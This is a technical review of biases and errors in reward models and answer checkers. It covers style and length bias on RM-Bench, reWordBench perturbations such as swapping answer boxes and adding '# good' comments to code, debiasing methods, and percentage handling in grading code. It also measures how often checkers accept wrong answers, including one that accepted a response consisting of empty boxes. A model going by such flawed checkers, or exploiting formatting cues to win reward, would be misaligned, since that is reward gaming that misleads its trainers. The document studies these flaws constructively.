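Hard accuracy was below 50% for 13 of the 20 reward models with the best overall scores in the original evaluation. Size helped only a little. Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, with 340 billion parameters, reached 56.1%. Liu, Yao and colleagues found that its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong responses only in safety. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong responses overlapped heavily, even though the model scores verbosity separately, which should keep style out of the correctness score.

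SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the opposite bias. It scored 69.4% on hard comparisons but only 57.5% on easy ones, so it tended to favour the plainer response. A judge that always chose the plainer response would score 100% on hard comparisons and 0% on easy ones, so high accuracy on hard comparisons is good evidence of a judge's quality only if accuracy on easy ones is also high.

By October 2025, judges that write out their reasoning had much better overall scores, averaged across easy, normal and hard comparisons. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 85.9% for its own 14-billion-parameter judge and 70.9% for the best scalar model in its comparison, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, although that model scored 95.1% on the original RewardBench. Even with perfect scores on easy and normal comparisons, the 14-billion-parameter judge would need at least 57.7% on hard ones to average 85.9%,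 so correctness must outweigh style in its verdicts overall. It takes 15.9 seconds per judgment on two high-end graphics processors, compared with 0.015 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter scalar model.

Newly trained scalar models still show the old pattern. In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) trained reward models on about 40,500 pairs from HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. They compared three ways of turning a model's internal numbers into a score. The first, the usual method, uses the numbers at the last token, and the second averages them over all tokens. The third, their own AdaJudge, adds a few layers and then combines several such readings with weights that depend on the prompt and response.

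| Base model and way of scoring | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, last token | 79.1% | 60.2% | 34.7% | 58.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, AdaJudge | 92.2% | 66.0% | 21.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, last token | 93.1% | 73.9% | 34.8% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, average | 86.0% | 72.2% | 43.6% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdaJudge | 93.5% | 76.8% | 43.0% | 71.1% |

On Phi-3.5-mini, AdaJudge raised the overall RM-Bench score, but hard accuracy fell by almost 14 points. The two simpler Qwen3-8B models have the same overall score, yet their hard accuracies differ by nearly nine points. Picking a reward model by its overall score can therefore lead to a more biased one.

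More careful data selection appears to help. Skywork selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million for its second generation of reward models, which Wang, Donoway and Murfet call the state of the art in resisting length and format bias. In September 2026, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026, *BiasReducer*) tested a small member of that family, with 1.7 billion parameters, and it scored 60.0% on hard comparisons. However, InternLM2-7B-reward scored 58.3% in their tests and 45.1% in the original table, so the two teams probably averaged the comparisons differently.

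### A box and a header

In the original RewardBench, a judge could identify the correct response in every mathematics pair by its formatting alone. The correct response always put its final answer in a box, with the LaTeX command \boxed{}, and the incorrect response always put its answer under the header "# Answer".

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found this in *reWordBench* and tested whether it mattered by swapping the two formats, leaving the working and the answers unchanged. In one pair of responses to a geometry question, the correct answer, 76, now appeared under the header and the incorrect one, 90, in the box. The swap alone reduced the reward models' accuracy from above 95% to as low as 73%.

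So part of the earlier accuracy came from the box. But the model must also have recognised many correct solutions, because its accuracy was still 73%, well above chance, when the format counted against the correct response. By the log-odds arithmetic used for RM-Bench, accuracy would be roughly 88% if the format favoured neither response.

The swap is one of 28 changes in reWordBench, all of which should leave the ranking of the two responses intact. They fall into three groups:

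- Controlled changes follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text or adding spaces around punctuation.
- Naturalistic changes imitate everyday noise. They include paraphrases, typing errors and translation into Spanish and back.
- Targeted changes apply to one subject. In Python problems, for example, the team added the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the incorrect one.

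The team tested seven scalar and three generative reward models, all among the best on RewardBench. Both types lost accuracy, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Many fell below 50% accuracy under the more adversarial changes. The scalar model with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. RewardBench had therefore overstated how good these models were and may also have ranked them wrongly.

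Some of the changes can alter the meaning, since a paraphrase can shift the sense and a typing error can hide a word. But the box swap and the code comments leave the mathematics and the program's behaviour unchanged.

### When layout deserves credit

Readers value clear layout. Numbered steps help someone following a recipe, and a longer explanation may answer a question that a short one leaves open. A labeller who prefers the tidier of two correct answers has expressed a real preference, and a reward model that learns it is working as intended. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a formatting change, such as wrapping a response in quotation marks, could justify a lower score, so they changed both responses in a pair and checked only whether the ranking stayed the same.

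On this view, a preference for good presentation is an error only when it overrides content. In the model above, s can be positive as long as it stays well below c. With c = 2.0 and s = 0.5, a judge would reward tidiness but seldom rank a wrong answer first because of it, and would get about 92% of easy, 88% of normal and 82% of hard comparisons right.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) applies a stricter standard. It counts a score difference as bias when length alone causes it and both answers are equally correct, though it doesn't require reward models to be neutral about length in general. Its test uses school mathematics questions, where an answer can be cut to a bare minimum or expanded to almost 500 words and still be correct. The stricter standard is reasonable for such questions because the extra words add nothing that the user needs. It suits requests for advice less well, because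 the extra words may contain help that the user wanted.

The choice of standard affects how to judge a remedy. Some loss of easy accuracy is expected when a remedy stops style from helping the correct response. A remedy goes too far if it penalises length that the task needs. *One Bias After Another* cites earlier research in which length corrections did this and harmed later performance.

### Training for equal scores on paraphrases

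Wu and colleagues proposed a remedy that acts during training. They had a language model paraphrase each response in the training data and added a penalty for scoring the two versions differently. Their data, HelpSteer2, contains ratings instead of winners, so the reward model learns to predict a rating s for response y to prompt x. With ỹ as the paraphrase, training minimises the average of

$$\left(r(x,y)-s\right)^2+\alpha\left(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\right)^2$$

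The first term is the ordinary prediction error. The second grows with the gap between the two scores, and the team set its weight α to 10.

Suppose the rating is 3. A model that scores the original at 3.4 and the paraphrase at 2.4 has a loss of 0.16 + 10 × 1.0, or 10.16. A model that scores both at 2.5 has a loss of 0.25, even though its score for the original is further from the rating. Trading accuracy for consistency in this way may explain the pattern in the results.

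| RewardBench section | Training | Original pairs | Changed pairs | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 |
| Chat | With penalty | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 |
| Chat Hard | With penalty | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 |
| Safety | With penalty | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 |
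| Reasoning | With penalty | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 |

On Chat Hard, the section with trick questions, the penalty cut the drop in accuracy from original to changed pairs almost in half. Accuracy fell by about four points on the original pairs and rose by 3.6 on the changed ones. On Safety, accuracy fell on both, so the smaller drop there reflects a lower starting point rather than better judgment. The team suspects this happened because the training data has no examples written specifically for safety.

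Extra data alone doesn't account for the gain. When the paraphrases were simply added as training examples with the same ratings, the drop on Chat Hard was 12.9 points. Surprisingly, the penalty barely changed the drop on paraphrased Chat Hard pairs, which went from 6.6 to 6.4 points. Nearly all the improvement was on pairs changed in other ways, none of which appeared in training.

The team also used the two reward models to select responses and to train a policy. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, acting as judge, preferred the results from the penalised model in up to 59% of comparisons. The same language model had written the paraphrases, so an independent judge would have provided stronger evidence. Because a paraphrase is usually about as long as the original, the method does little to reduce length bias directly.

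### Removing length and Markdown bias

Three methods from 2026 address style directly, each at a different point in the reward model's construction.

Sun and colleagues change the reward model's internal activity while it scores a response. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 responses in Markdown, each with a plain-text copy in the same words. The team looked for features that were consistently more active on the Markdown version and set the ten strongest to zero during scoring. Most of the candidate features were in the second to fourth layers, which suggests that the model detects Markdown early, as a surface pattern.

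This raised hard accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, without retraining. The largest gain was 10.3 points, for a reward model from the Tulu project, whose easy accuracy fell by 5.5 points. The method needs a ready-made autoencoder for the base model. The one used here reproduced the reward model's activity well only in the first ten layers, because it was trained on the base model, before reward training changed the later layers.

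Liu, Miao and colleagues leave the whole network alone except for its last step. A scalar reward model computes its score as w · h + b, where h is a list of internal numbers describing the response, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. For each attribute on a list drawn up in advance, such as length or confidence, the team estimates a direction C in which h moves as the attribute increases. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the new weights are

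$$w' = w-\lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C$$

Multiplying both sides by C gives w′ · C = (1 − λ)(w · C). At λ = 0 nothing changes, and at λ = 1 moving h along C no longer affects the score. The team picks the λ that changes the scores most while keeping the accuracy loss on held-out preference pairs below a fixed limit.

For a new set of responses, the method picks the attributes that most influence the scores. It needs no labels showing which responses are better, so it is easy to apply, but it can't check whether length is related to quality in that set.

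Across five reward models, average hard accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, compared with 56.8% after further training with RRM, an existing method. Another test used cases from Arena, a site where people vote between two chat responses, in which the voter had preferred the less elaborate one. The small Skywork model agreed with these voters 22.9% of the time before the edit and 39.7% after it, while RM-Mistral-7B went from 20.3% to 56.1%. A judge that always chose the plainer response would score perfectly on this test, so the gains show that the models' preference for elaborate style weakened but can't show that their judgment improved.

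Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted a reward model's training data. They first trained the model, based on Gemma 2 9B, on 74,508 Skywork pairs, then sampled many slightly altered versions of it. If the loss on a training pair tends to fall in the same versions as the loss on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve hard accuracy. The team used these relationships to calculate a weight for every pair, aiming to lower the loss on hard comparisons and raise it on easy ones, and then retrained the model. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs the team swapped the chosen and rejected labels.

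| RM-Bench domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1% → 92.8% | 98.6% → 99.4% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |
| Overall | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |

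In chat, the method removed the bias almost completely, since easy and hard accuracy are now equal. On safety prompts that the model should answer, the method overcorrected. The right response there is often a full answer and the wrong one a short refusal, so a reward model trained not to favour length starts to score refusals higher. The team traced much of the fall in easy accuracy to 2,112 training pairs of this kind, most of which had received low weights. Restoring those weights to 1 cut the fall from 44 points to 13 without reducing the overall gain on hard comparisons.

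A version with separate targets for each domain avoided the collapse but gained only 10.2 points on hard comparisons, against 14.2 for the simpler version. It also lost more on RewardBench 2, 4.3 points against 1.4. Calculating the relationships took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors. The resulting weights worked almost as well or better on smaller and larger Gemma 2 models, but improved Llama 3.1 8B by only 2.8 points. The team used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the result, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings, so neither is a fully independent test.

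Results on code hardly changed, probably because the original reward model could barely tell correct programs from incorrect ones. Its normal accuracy, measured on pairs of programs with the same style, was 52.2%, barely better than chance, so c in the earlier model is close to zero. Removing all influence of style from such a judge would bring its hard accuracy up to about 50%, and going further would require a judge that can tell working code from broken code.

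## When a mathematical answer must be a percentage

The form of the final number, unlike headings or extra length, can affect whether a mathematical answer is right, because some questions require a particular form. In the cycling example, 14 of 40 pupils cycle to school and the question is what percentage that is. Responses might end in 35%, 35, 0.35, 7/20 or 0.35%. The first four are defensible, and the last is wrong by a factor of 100.

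### Value, unit and form

The percent sign means "divided by 100", so 35% and 0.35 are the same number. People also treat the sign as a unit. If a question asks for a distance in kilometres, the answer can be written as 16 without the unit, and if it asks for a percentage, the answer can be written as 35. A judge therefore has to consider an answer's value, its unit (which the answer can state or leave to the question), and its form, or notation.

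| Answer | Value | Unit | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Correct | Stated | Percentage |
| 35 | Correct if the question supplies "per cent", otherwise 100 times too large | Left to the question | Percentage without its sign |
| 0.35 | Correct | None needed | Decimal |
| 7/20 | Correct | None needed | Fraction |
| 0.35% | 0.0035, which is 100 times too small | Stated | Percentage |

If the correct answer is 35%, then 0.35 has the right value but isn't written as a percentage. A judge that only looked for a percent sign would wrongly pick 0.35%, which is a hundred times too small.

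If the correct answer is 35%, whether 0.35 deserves credit depends on the wording of the question. "Give your answer as a percentage" makes the form a requirement, and 0.35 doesn't meet it. In "What percentage of the pupils cycle to school?", the word "percentage" names a quantity. Since 0.35 equals 35%, a reasonable marker could accept it, although a strict one might not. If a worksheet prints a blank followed by a percent sign, 0.35 is clearly wrong, because writing it in the blank produces 0.35%.

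### Four rules applied to five answers

Suppose a developer stores 35% as the reference answer. The simplest rule, exact string match, accepts only those three characters. The next rule compares numbers. Let v be the value of the reference and a the value of the response's answer, with a percent sign counting as division by 100 in both. Numerical equality accepts the answer if a = v. A more tolerant rule also accepts answers that are 100 times larger or smaller:

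$$a \in \left\{\frac{v}{100},\; v,\; 100v\right\}$$

If v = 0.35, the permitted values are 0.0035, 0.35 and 35. Under the fourth rule, a human or model judge reads the question and applies its wording correctly.

| Answer | Exact string match | Numerical equality | Tolerant rule | Judge, if the question leaves the form open | Judge, if the question demands a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
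| 35% | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 35 | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 0.35 | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 7/20 | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 0.35% | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject |

If the correct answer is 35% and the question doesn't specify a form, exact matching wrongly rejects 35, 0.35 and 7/20. Numerical equality wrongly rejects only 35, and the tolerant rule wrongly accepts 0.35%.

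When the question requires a percentage, exact matching does best, and its only error is rejecting 35. Numerical equality also wrongly rejects 35, and it accepts 0.35 and 7/20, which are now wrong. The tolerant rule accepts all five answers, including three that are wrong.

The verdicts also depend on how the developer wrote the reference. If the reference is 35 with no percent sign, numerical equality rejects 35%, the clearest of the five answers, because 35% equals 0.35, not 35. With that reference, the tolerant rule accepts the first four answers and rejects 0.35%, but it would also accept 3,500.

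### Percentage rules in grading code

Answer checkers in use follow versions of these rules. Several open mathematics projects, including DeepSeek-Math, share a function called math_equal, which compares a response's answer with a reference. Its include_percentage option, which is on by default, makes the function also accept the reference divided by 100 or multiplied by 100, whether or not either answer contains a percent sign.

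The option therefore affects questions that don't involve percentages. If a question asks how many centimetres there are in a metre, the reference is 100, and the function also accepts 1 and 10,000. The tolerance avoids rejecting right answers when a dataset stores some percentages as 35 and others as 0.35. But it also means the function can't detect an error of a factor of 100, which is a likely mistake in a percentage problem.

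An early version of math_equal couldn't convert "35%" to a number, so the option affected only numbers written without a percent sign. A later version converts 35% to 0.35. inclusionAI's AReaL, a system for training language models by reinforcement learning, includes a copy of it, again with the option on by default. The later version accepts 0.35% when the reference answer is 35%, because 0.0035 is one of the three permitted values.

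The early version of the function doesn't count a fraction such as 7/20 as a plain number, so it passes the fraction to an algebra package and compares it only with the reference itself. If the reference is 35, a response that ends in 0.35 gets credit and one that ends in 7/20 doesn't, although the two are equal.

Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, another widely used checker, converts percentages as a special case before it compares answers as text, as numbers within a set precision and as algebraic expressions. One user reported that it rejected 28 when the other answer was 28%, the same error that numerical equality makes with 35, and proposed treating the bare number as a percentage. A checker could keep numerical equality and, when only one of the two answers has a percent sign, also accept the bare number if it matches when read as a percentage. It would then judge all five answers correctly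 for a question that leaves the form open, and would still distinguish 100 centimetres from 1.

Teachers who mark by computer have the same problem. An undated guide from the University of Waterloo notes that students may give a probability of 0.2 as 0.2, 20% or 20. Its marking code divides the number by 100 if the answer contains a percent sign or the number is greater than 1. Under this rule 35%, 35 and 0.35 all become 0.35, while 0.35% becomes 0.0035 and is marked wrong. The rule works because a probability can't exceed 1, so it would be wrong for most other questions. It also misreads a student who writes 0.5 to mean half a percent.

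All of these programs compare the response's answer with the reference and don't use the question. They can be strict or lenient about percentages in general, but they can't accept 0.35 for one wording of the question and reject it for another.

### Percentage rules in judge prompts

A language model that checks answers can read the question, but its verdict also depends on its developers' instructions. In *Classroom Final Exam*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to check answers to 449 university problems in science, engineering and mathematics. The model first extracts the final values from a response, then compares them with the reference values. The instructions for the comparison list 0.5 as a correct match for 50%. The judge can receive the question as context, but if it followed this example, it would accept a decimal even where the question demanded a percentage.

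The extraction step creates a separate risk. For numerical answers, Gao and colleagues instruct the model to keep only the number, without the unit. If the model treats the percent sign as a unit, it shortens 0.35% to 0.35. The comparison step can then match 0.35 with a reference of 35%, so the wrong answer passes even though the model followed its instructions at both steps.

*CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) tells its judge to ignore units, so that 16 matches 16 km, and to accept a correct number that lacks its unit. If the percent sign counts as a unit, the judge should accept 35 for 35%, which a test of numerical equality would reject. The same prompt allows mathematically equivalent answers, so 0.35 also matches 35%. But a judge that applied both rules could drop the sign from an answer of 0.35%, convert the reference from 35% to 0.35 and wrongly declare a match. A capable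 model would probably notice the mistake, but the written rules don't exclude it.

The prompt also treats answers as equivalent if they agree after rounding to two decimal places, which makes the check stricter for percentages than for decimals. Suppose 17 of 48 pupils cycle, which is 35.42%. An answer rounded to the nearest whole per cent passes as the decimal 0.35, because 0.3542 rounds to 0.35, but fails as a percentage, because 35 doesn't agree with 35.42.

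Feng and colleagues do instruct the judge to determine whether the question "requires exact matching or allows equivalence", which could enforce a requested form. For a question that demands a percentage, this conflicts with the instructions to ignore differences in formatting, and the prompt gives no order of priority. Their analysis of earlier checkers suggests that form often causes errors. In about 63,000 cases on which language-model judges had disagreed, they attributed 16% of the errors to answers whose structure broke the required format.

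### Scores that barely depend on the question

A scalar reward model receives the question along with the response, so it could in principle learn to reward the requested form. How well it can learn this depends on how much the question influences its scores. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured that influence in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* by deleting or changing parts of the input.

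The team tested four reward models that estimate the probability that a mathematical solution is correct. Three are process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and the team used the final step's score. The fourth is an outcome reward model, which scores the solution as a whole. For the main comparison, the team generated 32 solutions to each question and measured how much each change shifted a smaller Skywork model's score.

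Deleting the question changed the scores least. Deleting the first or second half of the working changed them more, and leaving only the boxed final answer changed them most. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones or pairing each solution with a different question also affected the scores more than deleting the question did, and the random numbers had the largest effect. A contradiction between question and solution changes the score, so the reward models do use the question when it is present, but they give nearly the same score without it.

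The likely reason is that a worked solution repeats most of the question but is less likely to repeat the requested form of the answer. If a response begins "14 of the 40 pupils cycle, so we divide 14 by 40", a judge can check the arithmetic from the response alone, because the numbers and the operation are both there. But a response that ends in 0.35 usually doesn't include the instruction to give a percentage.

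Xu and colleagues also used the reward models for best-of-N selection. The figures below are average accuracies on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Policy, judge and number of samples | One response, no selection | Judge sees the question | Judge sees no question | Judge sees the wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Skywork 1.5B, N = 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Qwen 7B, Skywork 7B, N = 16 | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
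| Llama 1B, outcome reward model, N = 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 1B, process reward model, N = 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

With the Qwen policy, deleting the question reduced the gain from selection by at most 0.4 points, but that gain was only two or three points to begin with. The effect is clearer with the Llama policy because its responses vary more in quality. There, selection with the outcome reward model gained 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it, so the response alone was enough for a little under three quarters of the benefit.

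A short calculation shows why such a judge can hardly enforce a requested form. Take two responses with the same working, A ending in 35% and B ending in 0.35. A judge that enforces the form must score A higher if the question says "as a percentage" and B higher if it says "as a decimal". Let g be A's score minus B's. If deleting the question changes any score by at most ε, then each score stays within ε of a value that doesn't depend on the question, and so

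$$\left|\,g(\text{percentage}) - g(\text{decimal})\,\right| \le 4\varepsilon$$

Suppose ε is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A's lead under one wording and B's lead under the other then add up to at most 0.08, so at least one lead is 0.04 or less. A small difference in the wording of the two solutions could easily outweigh a lead of that size.

The calculation assumes that ε is also small for questions that specify a form, which Xu and colleagues didn't test. A reward model's score might not depend on the question when the solution makes it redundant, but still change when the question asks for a percentage and the solution ends in a decimal, as it does with contradictory numbers. The four models also specialise in mathematical correctness. The scores of a general preference model, trained on comparisons in which labellers cared whether responses followed instructions, may depend more on the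 question.

### The mathematics questions in RewardBench 2

Checking whether an answer has the right value is hard even when the question doesn't require a particular form. For the Math domain of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues started with users' questions, ranging from school geometry to university chemistry and calculus. They sampled five responses from each of eight language models and took the most common answer as the reference. They then used another language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to mark which responses matched it. The responses differed in rounding and units, and some were long and hard to compare with a short reference. The marking model also made mistakes, so the team checked all 183 sets of responses by hand.

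One question gives the angles of a triangle as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. The right response calls it an acute scalene triangle. The three wrong ones call it obtuse, two of them after claiming that 80° is more than 90°. A checker whose reference answer is just "acute" would need to accept "an acute scalene triangle" as correct. One of the wrong answers is in a box and the other two are in plain text, but all three are wrong because of their content.

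Malik and colleagues found that the Math score depends heavily on the base model. They compared reward models trained on the same two preference collections. The one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6%, and the one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a model ten times larger, scored 69.9%. These scores are effectively level, since they differ by only three prompts (131 right against 128). The one built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 61.7%. The team attributes the Qwen result to the strength of Qwen's instruction-tuned models at mathematics.

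Training choices can erase this advantage. Trained only on the Tulu preferences, the Qwen-based reward model scored 70.5% after one pass through the data but 64.5% after two, almost the same as the 63.9% scored by the small Llama model trained on the same preferences.

Generative judges do better on this domain, perhaps because they can work out the answer before choosing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8%, compared with 77.6% for the best scalar model in the table. These scores don't measure sensitivity to a requested form, because the domain labels responses right or wrong by whether the answer is correct.

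### Scoring several acceptable forms

If a question doesn't specify the form of the answer, 35%, 0.35 and 7/20 are equally right, and a reward model should score them about equally. The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 tests something similar, using questions with several different right answers rather than one answer written in several ways. It checks whether right answers score higher than wrong ones, and whether the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the right answers.

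Suppose a reward model gives 35% a score of 3.0, 0.35 a score of 2.7, 7/20 a score of 2.5 and the wrong answer 0.35% a score of 1.4. The scores of the right answers span 0.5 points, and the gap between the lowest of them and the wrong answer is 1.1, so the model passes both tests. If 0.35% scored 2.2 instead, the ranking would still be correct, but the gap would shrink to 0.3 and the model would fail the second test. A policy in training would then gain 0.5 points by changing 7/20 to 35%, but only 0.3 by correcting 0.35%, which is wrong by a factor of 100, to 7/20.

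A reward model can learn to prefer one notation from its labels. If labellers choose 35% over 0.35 in 70% of comparisons where both are acceptable, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when 35% scores higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This gap reflects a mild preference shared by most labellers, but the policy receives it as extra reward every time it answers such a question with a percentage. The reward model would learn to score the two forms equally only if labellers chose each one half the time.

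Malik and colleagues' results suggest that training data matters a great deal here. On the Qwen 7B base, reward models scored 62.4% on Ties when trained on the Tulu preferences, 56.0% on Skywork's and 87.6% on both. Combining the datasets helped much less on the Llama 8B base, where the scores were 69.1% and 71.1% with the separate datasets and 76.4% with both. The experiments don't show why the two bases differed, and with only 102 prompts, the smaller changes could be due to chance.

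A reward model can get a high Ties score and still misjudge answers to questions that demand a percentage. If it always gave 35% and 0.35 the same score, it would be right when the question leaves the form open and wrong when the question specifies one. Neither Malik and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues measured whether learned reward models adjust their scores when a question specifies the form. A direct test would give a reward model the same two responses, one ending in 35% and the other in 0.35, under a question that asks for a percentage and again under one that asks for a decimal. A model that always scored the percentage higher would get exactly half of these comparisons right, and only a model that used the wording of the question could do consistently better.

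## How often answer checkers reject right answers and accept wrong ones

An answer checker has to decide whether two pieces of text give the same answer, and percentages are one case of this general problem. The checker makes a false negative when it rejects a correct response and a false positive when it accepts an incorrect one. Published rates for these errors range from almost zero to more than a third, partly because some checkers make more errors than others and partly because researchers divide the same kind of count by different totals.

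### Extract, normalise, compare

A rule-based checker is a program that extracts the final answer from the response, usually by finding the last \boxed{} command. It then normalises the answer, rewriting it in a standard form, for example by deleting spaces, and compares the result with the reference answer as text, as a number or as an algebraic expression.

Extraction, normalisation and comparison can each go wrong. Extraction fails if the response states the right answer in a sentence without boxing it. If a response boxes several different answers, a checker that reads only the last one may accept it even though it gives no single final answer. Normalisation can leave something harmless in place, such as a full stop, or delete something that matters, such as a percent sign. Comparison fails when the program doesn't match two equal expressions. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng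 and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of 0.5π and 90°, and of 3 hours and 180 minutes. A comparison that allows for rounding can also accept a wrong number that is close to the right one.

A model-based checker uses a language model to compare answers, often with the question included in the input. Some models give the verdict directly, and others reason in writing first. Nobody has to write a rule for converting hours to minutes, because the model has already learned how they relate. But a language model can also misjudge answers that a few lines of code would compare correctly.

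### An audit with rewritten answers

Counting a checker's errors normally requires people or a stronger model to decide which responses are right. In a September audit, *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) avoided this by rewriting correct answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or multiplying the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number. A checker that rejects such a rewrite has produced a false negative. The audit also used rewrites that do change the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number, and a checker that accepts one of these has produced a false positive.

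The audit started from 4,990 reference answers. Of these, 2,990 came from public mathematics datasets, and Xin generated the other 2,000 to cover rarer forms such as sets and intervals. Using 43 kinds of rewrite and four checkers, the audit produced 307,420 verdicts. Two of the checkers are configurations of Math-Verify: the default, which reads LaTeX, and one that reads only plain expressions. The third is the text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math, and the fourth is a cascade that tries an exact text match, then a numerical comparison, then the algebra package SymPy.

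| Checker | Rewrites of correct answers tested | Accepted | Accepted out of all 31,266 rewrites (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 87% |
| SymPy cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 42% |

Xin describes the range from 53.8% to 95.2% as a difference on identical inputs, but the number of rewrites varies because the audit scores each checker only on the kinds it is meant to handle. The last column uses the audit's other figures to make the four scores comparable, and there the normaliser no longer beats the cascade. The normaliser also loses its lead when Xin leaves out the 2,000 generated answers, scoring 87.8% to the cascade's 88.3%.

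The normaliser and the cascade fail on nearly the same rewrites. The normaliser rejects them, while the cascade can't parse them as mathematical expressions and returns no verdict. Whenever the cascade did return a verdict on a correct answer, it was right. Xin counts the two kinds of failure separately because they need different repairs, but a training program that gives no reward without a verdict would treat them alike.

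Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's default configuration. It accepts \frac{1}{2}, for example, but rejects the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break. The exact share depends on Xin's choice of rewrites, about half of which changed only whitespace or punctuation, so the rejection rates are more informative. The default configuration rejected 37.2% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites and about 3% of all the others. It also rejected 37.5% of the rewritten sets, but there were only 634 of these, so they added few failures. Sets could be the main cause of failures on a dataset with many questions about them.

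The false positives came from one line of the cascade. It accepts a number a if the difference from the reference v is small relative to v:

$$|a - v| \le 10^{-4}\,|v|$$

This lets 0.33333 pass for 1/3. But for an answer that is off by one, the left side is 1, so the condition holds whenever v is at least 10,000. The cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers where v was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 where it was not. With a reference of 1,000,000, it would accept any answer within 100 of it. A reader could not infer this threshold from the average false-positive rate on the test, which was 16.0%. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer. A developer could fix the fault by requiring an exact match when the reference is a whole number.

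Xin, an independent researcher, is the audit's only author. Xin ran no training, so the audit can't show how much these errors would harm a policy. Language models also don't produce the rewrites in the proportions Xin chose. For example, they seldom put a full stop inside the box with the answer. Xin has published the code and the individual verdicts, so others can recompute the rates with a different mix of rewrites.

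### Counts from real responses

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted the errors that a rule-based checker and a model-based checker made when judging answers by the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 500 problems from the MATH dataset.

| Checker | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 52 | 0 |
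| Model-based | 81 | 168 |

One problem asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands hold treasure, if each has a one-in-five chance. The reference answer is 448/15625. The response gave the equal decimal, 0.028672, but the rule-based checker rejected it because its form didn't match the fraction. The model-based checker also rejected it, although dividing 448 by 15625 is enough to show the match. Math-Verify, which the team ran as a further check, accepted it.

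Another problem asks for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... − 100. The correct answer is −50. The response misquoted the sum and then printed a long row of empty boxes, but the model-based checker gave it full marks.

The model-based checker's counts are so poor that its verdicts carried almost no information. A checker is informative only if it accepts correct responses more often than incorrect ones, which means that its false-negative rate and false-positive rate must add up to less than 1. If C of the 500 responses were correct, the sum of the two rates is

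$$\frac{81}{C} + \frac{168}{500 - C}$$

Cai and colleagues don't give C, but the expression is lowest, at 0.96, when C is about 205. So the checker accepted correct responses at most about 4 percentage points more often than incorrect ones. If more than 252 responses were correct, it accepted incorrect ones more often.

These counts describe one model-based checker, which the team doesn't name, and other models do much better. The team separately tested TinyV, a small language model trained as a checker, on answers that the rules had rejected. TinyV accepted 93% of the correct ones and 3% of the incorrect ones.

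### Where the 38% figure comes from

Xin credits Cai and colleagues with measuring false-negative rates near 38% on real model outputs, but their own count is 52 out of 500, or 10.4%. The 38% figure appears in their introduction, where they cite the paper that introduced TinyV.

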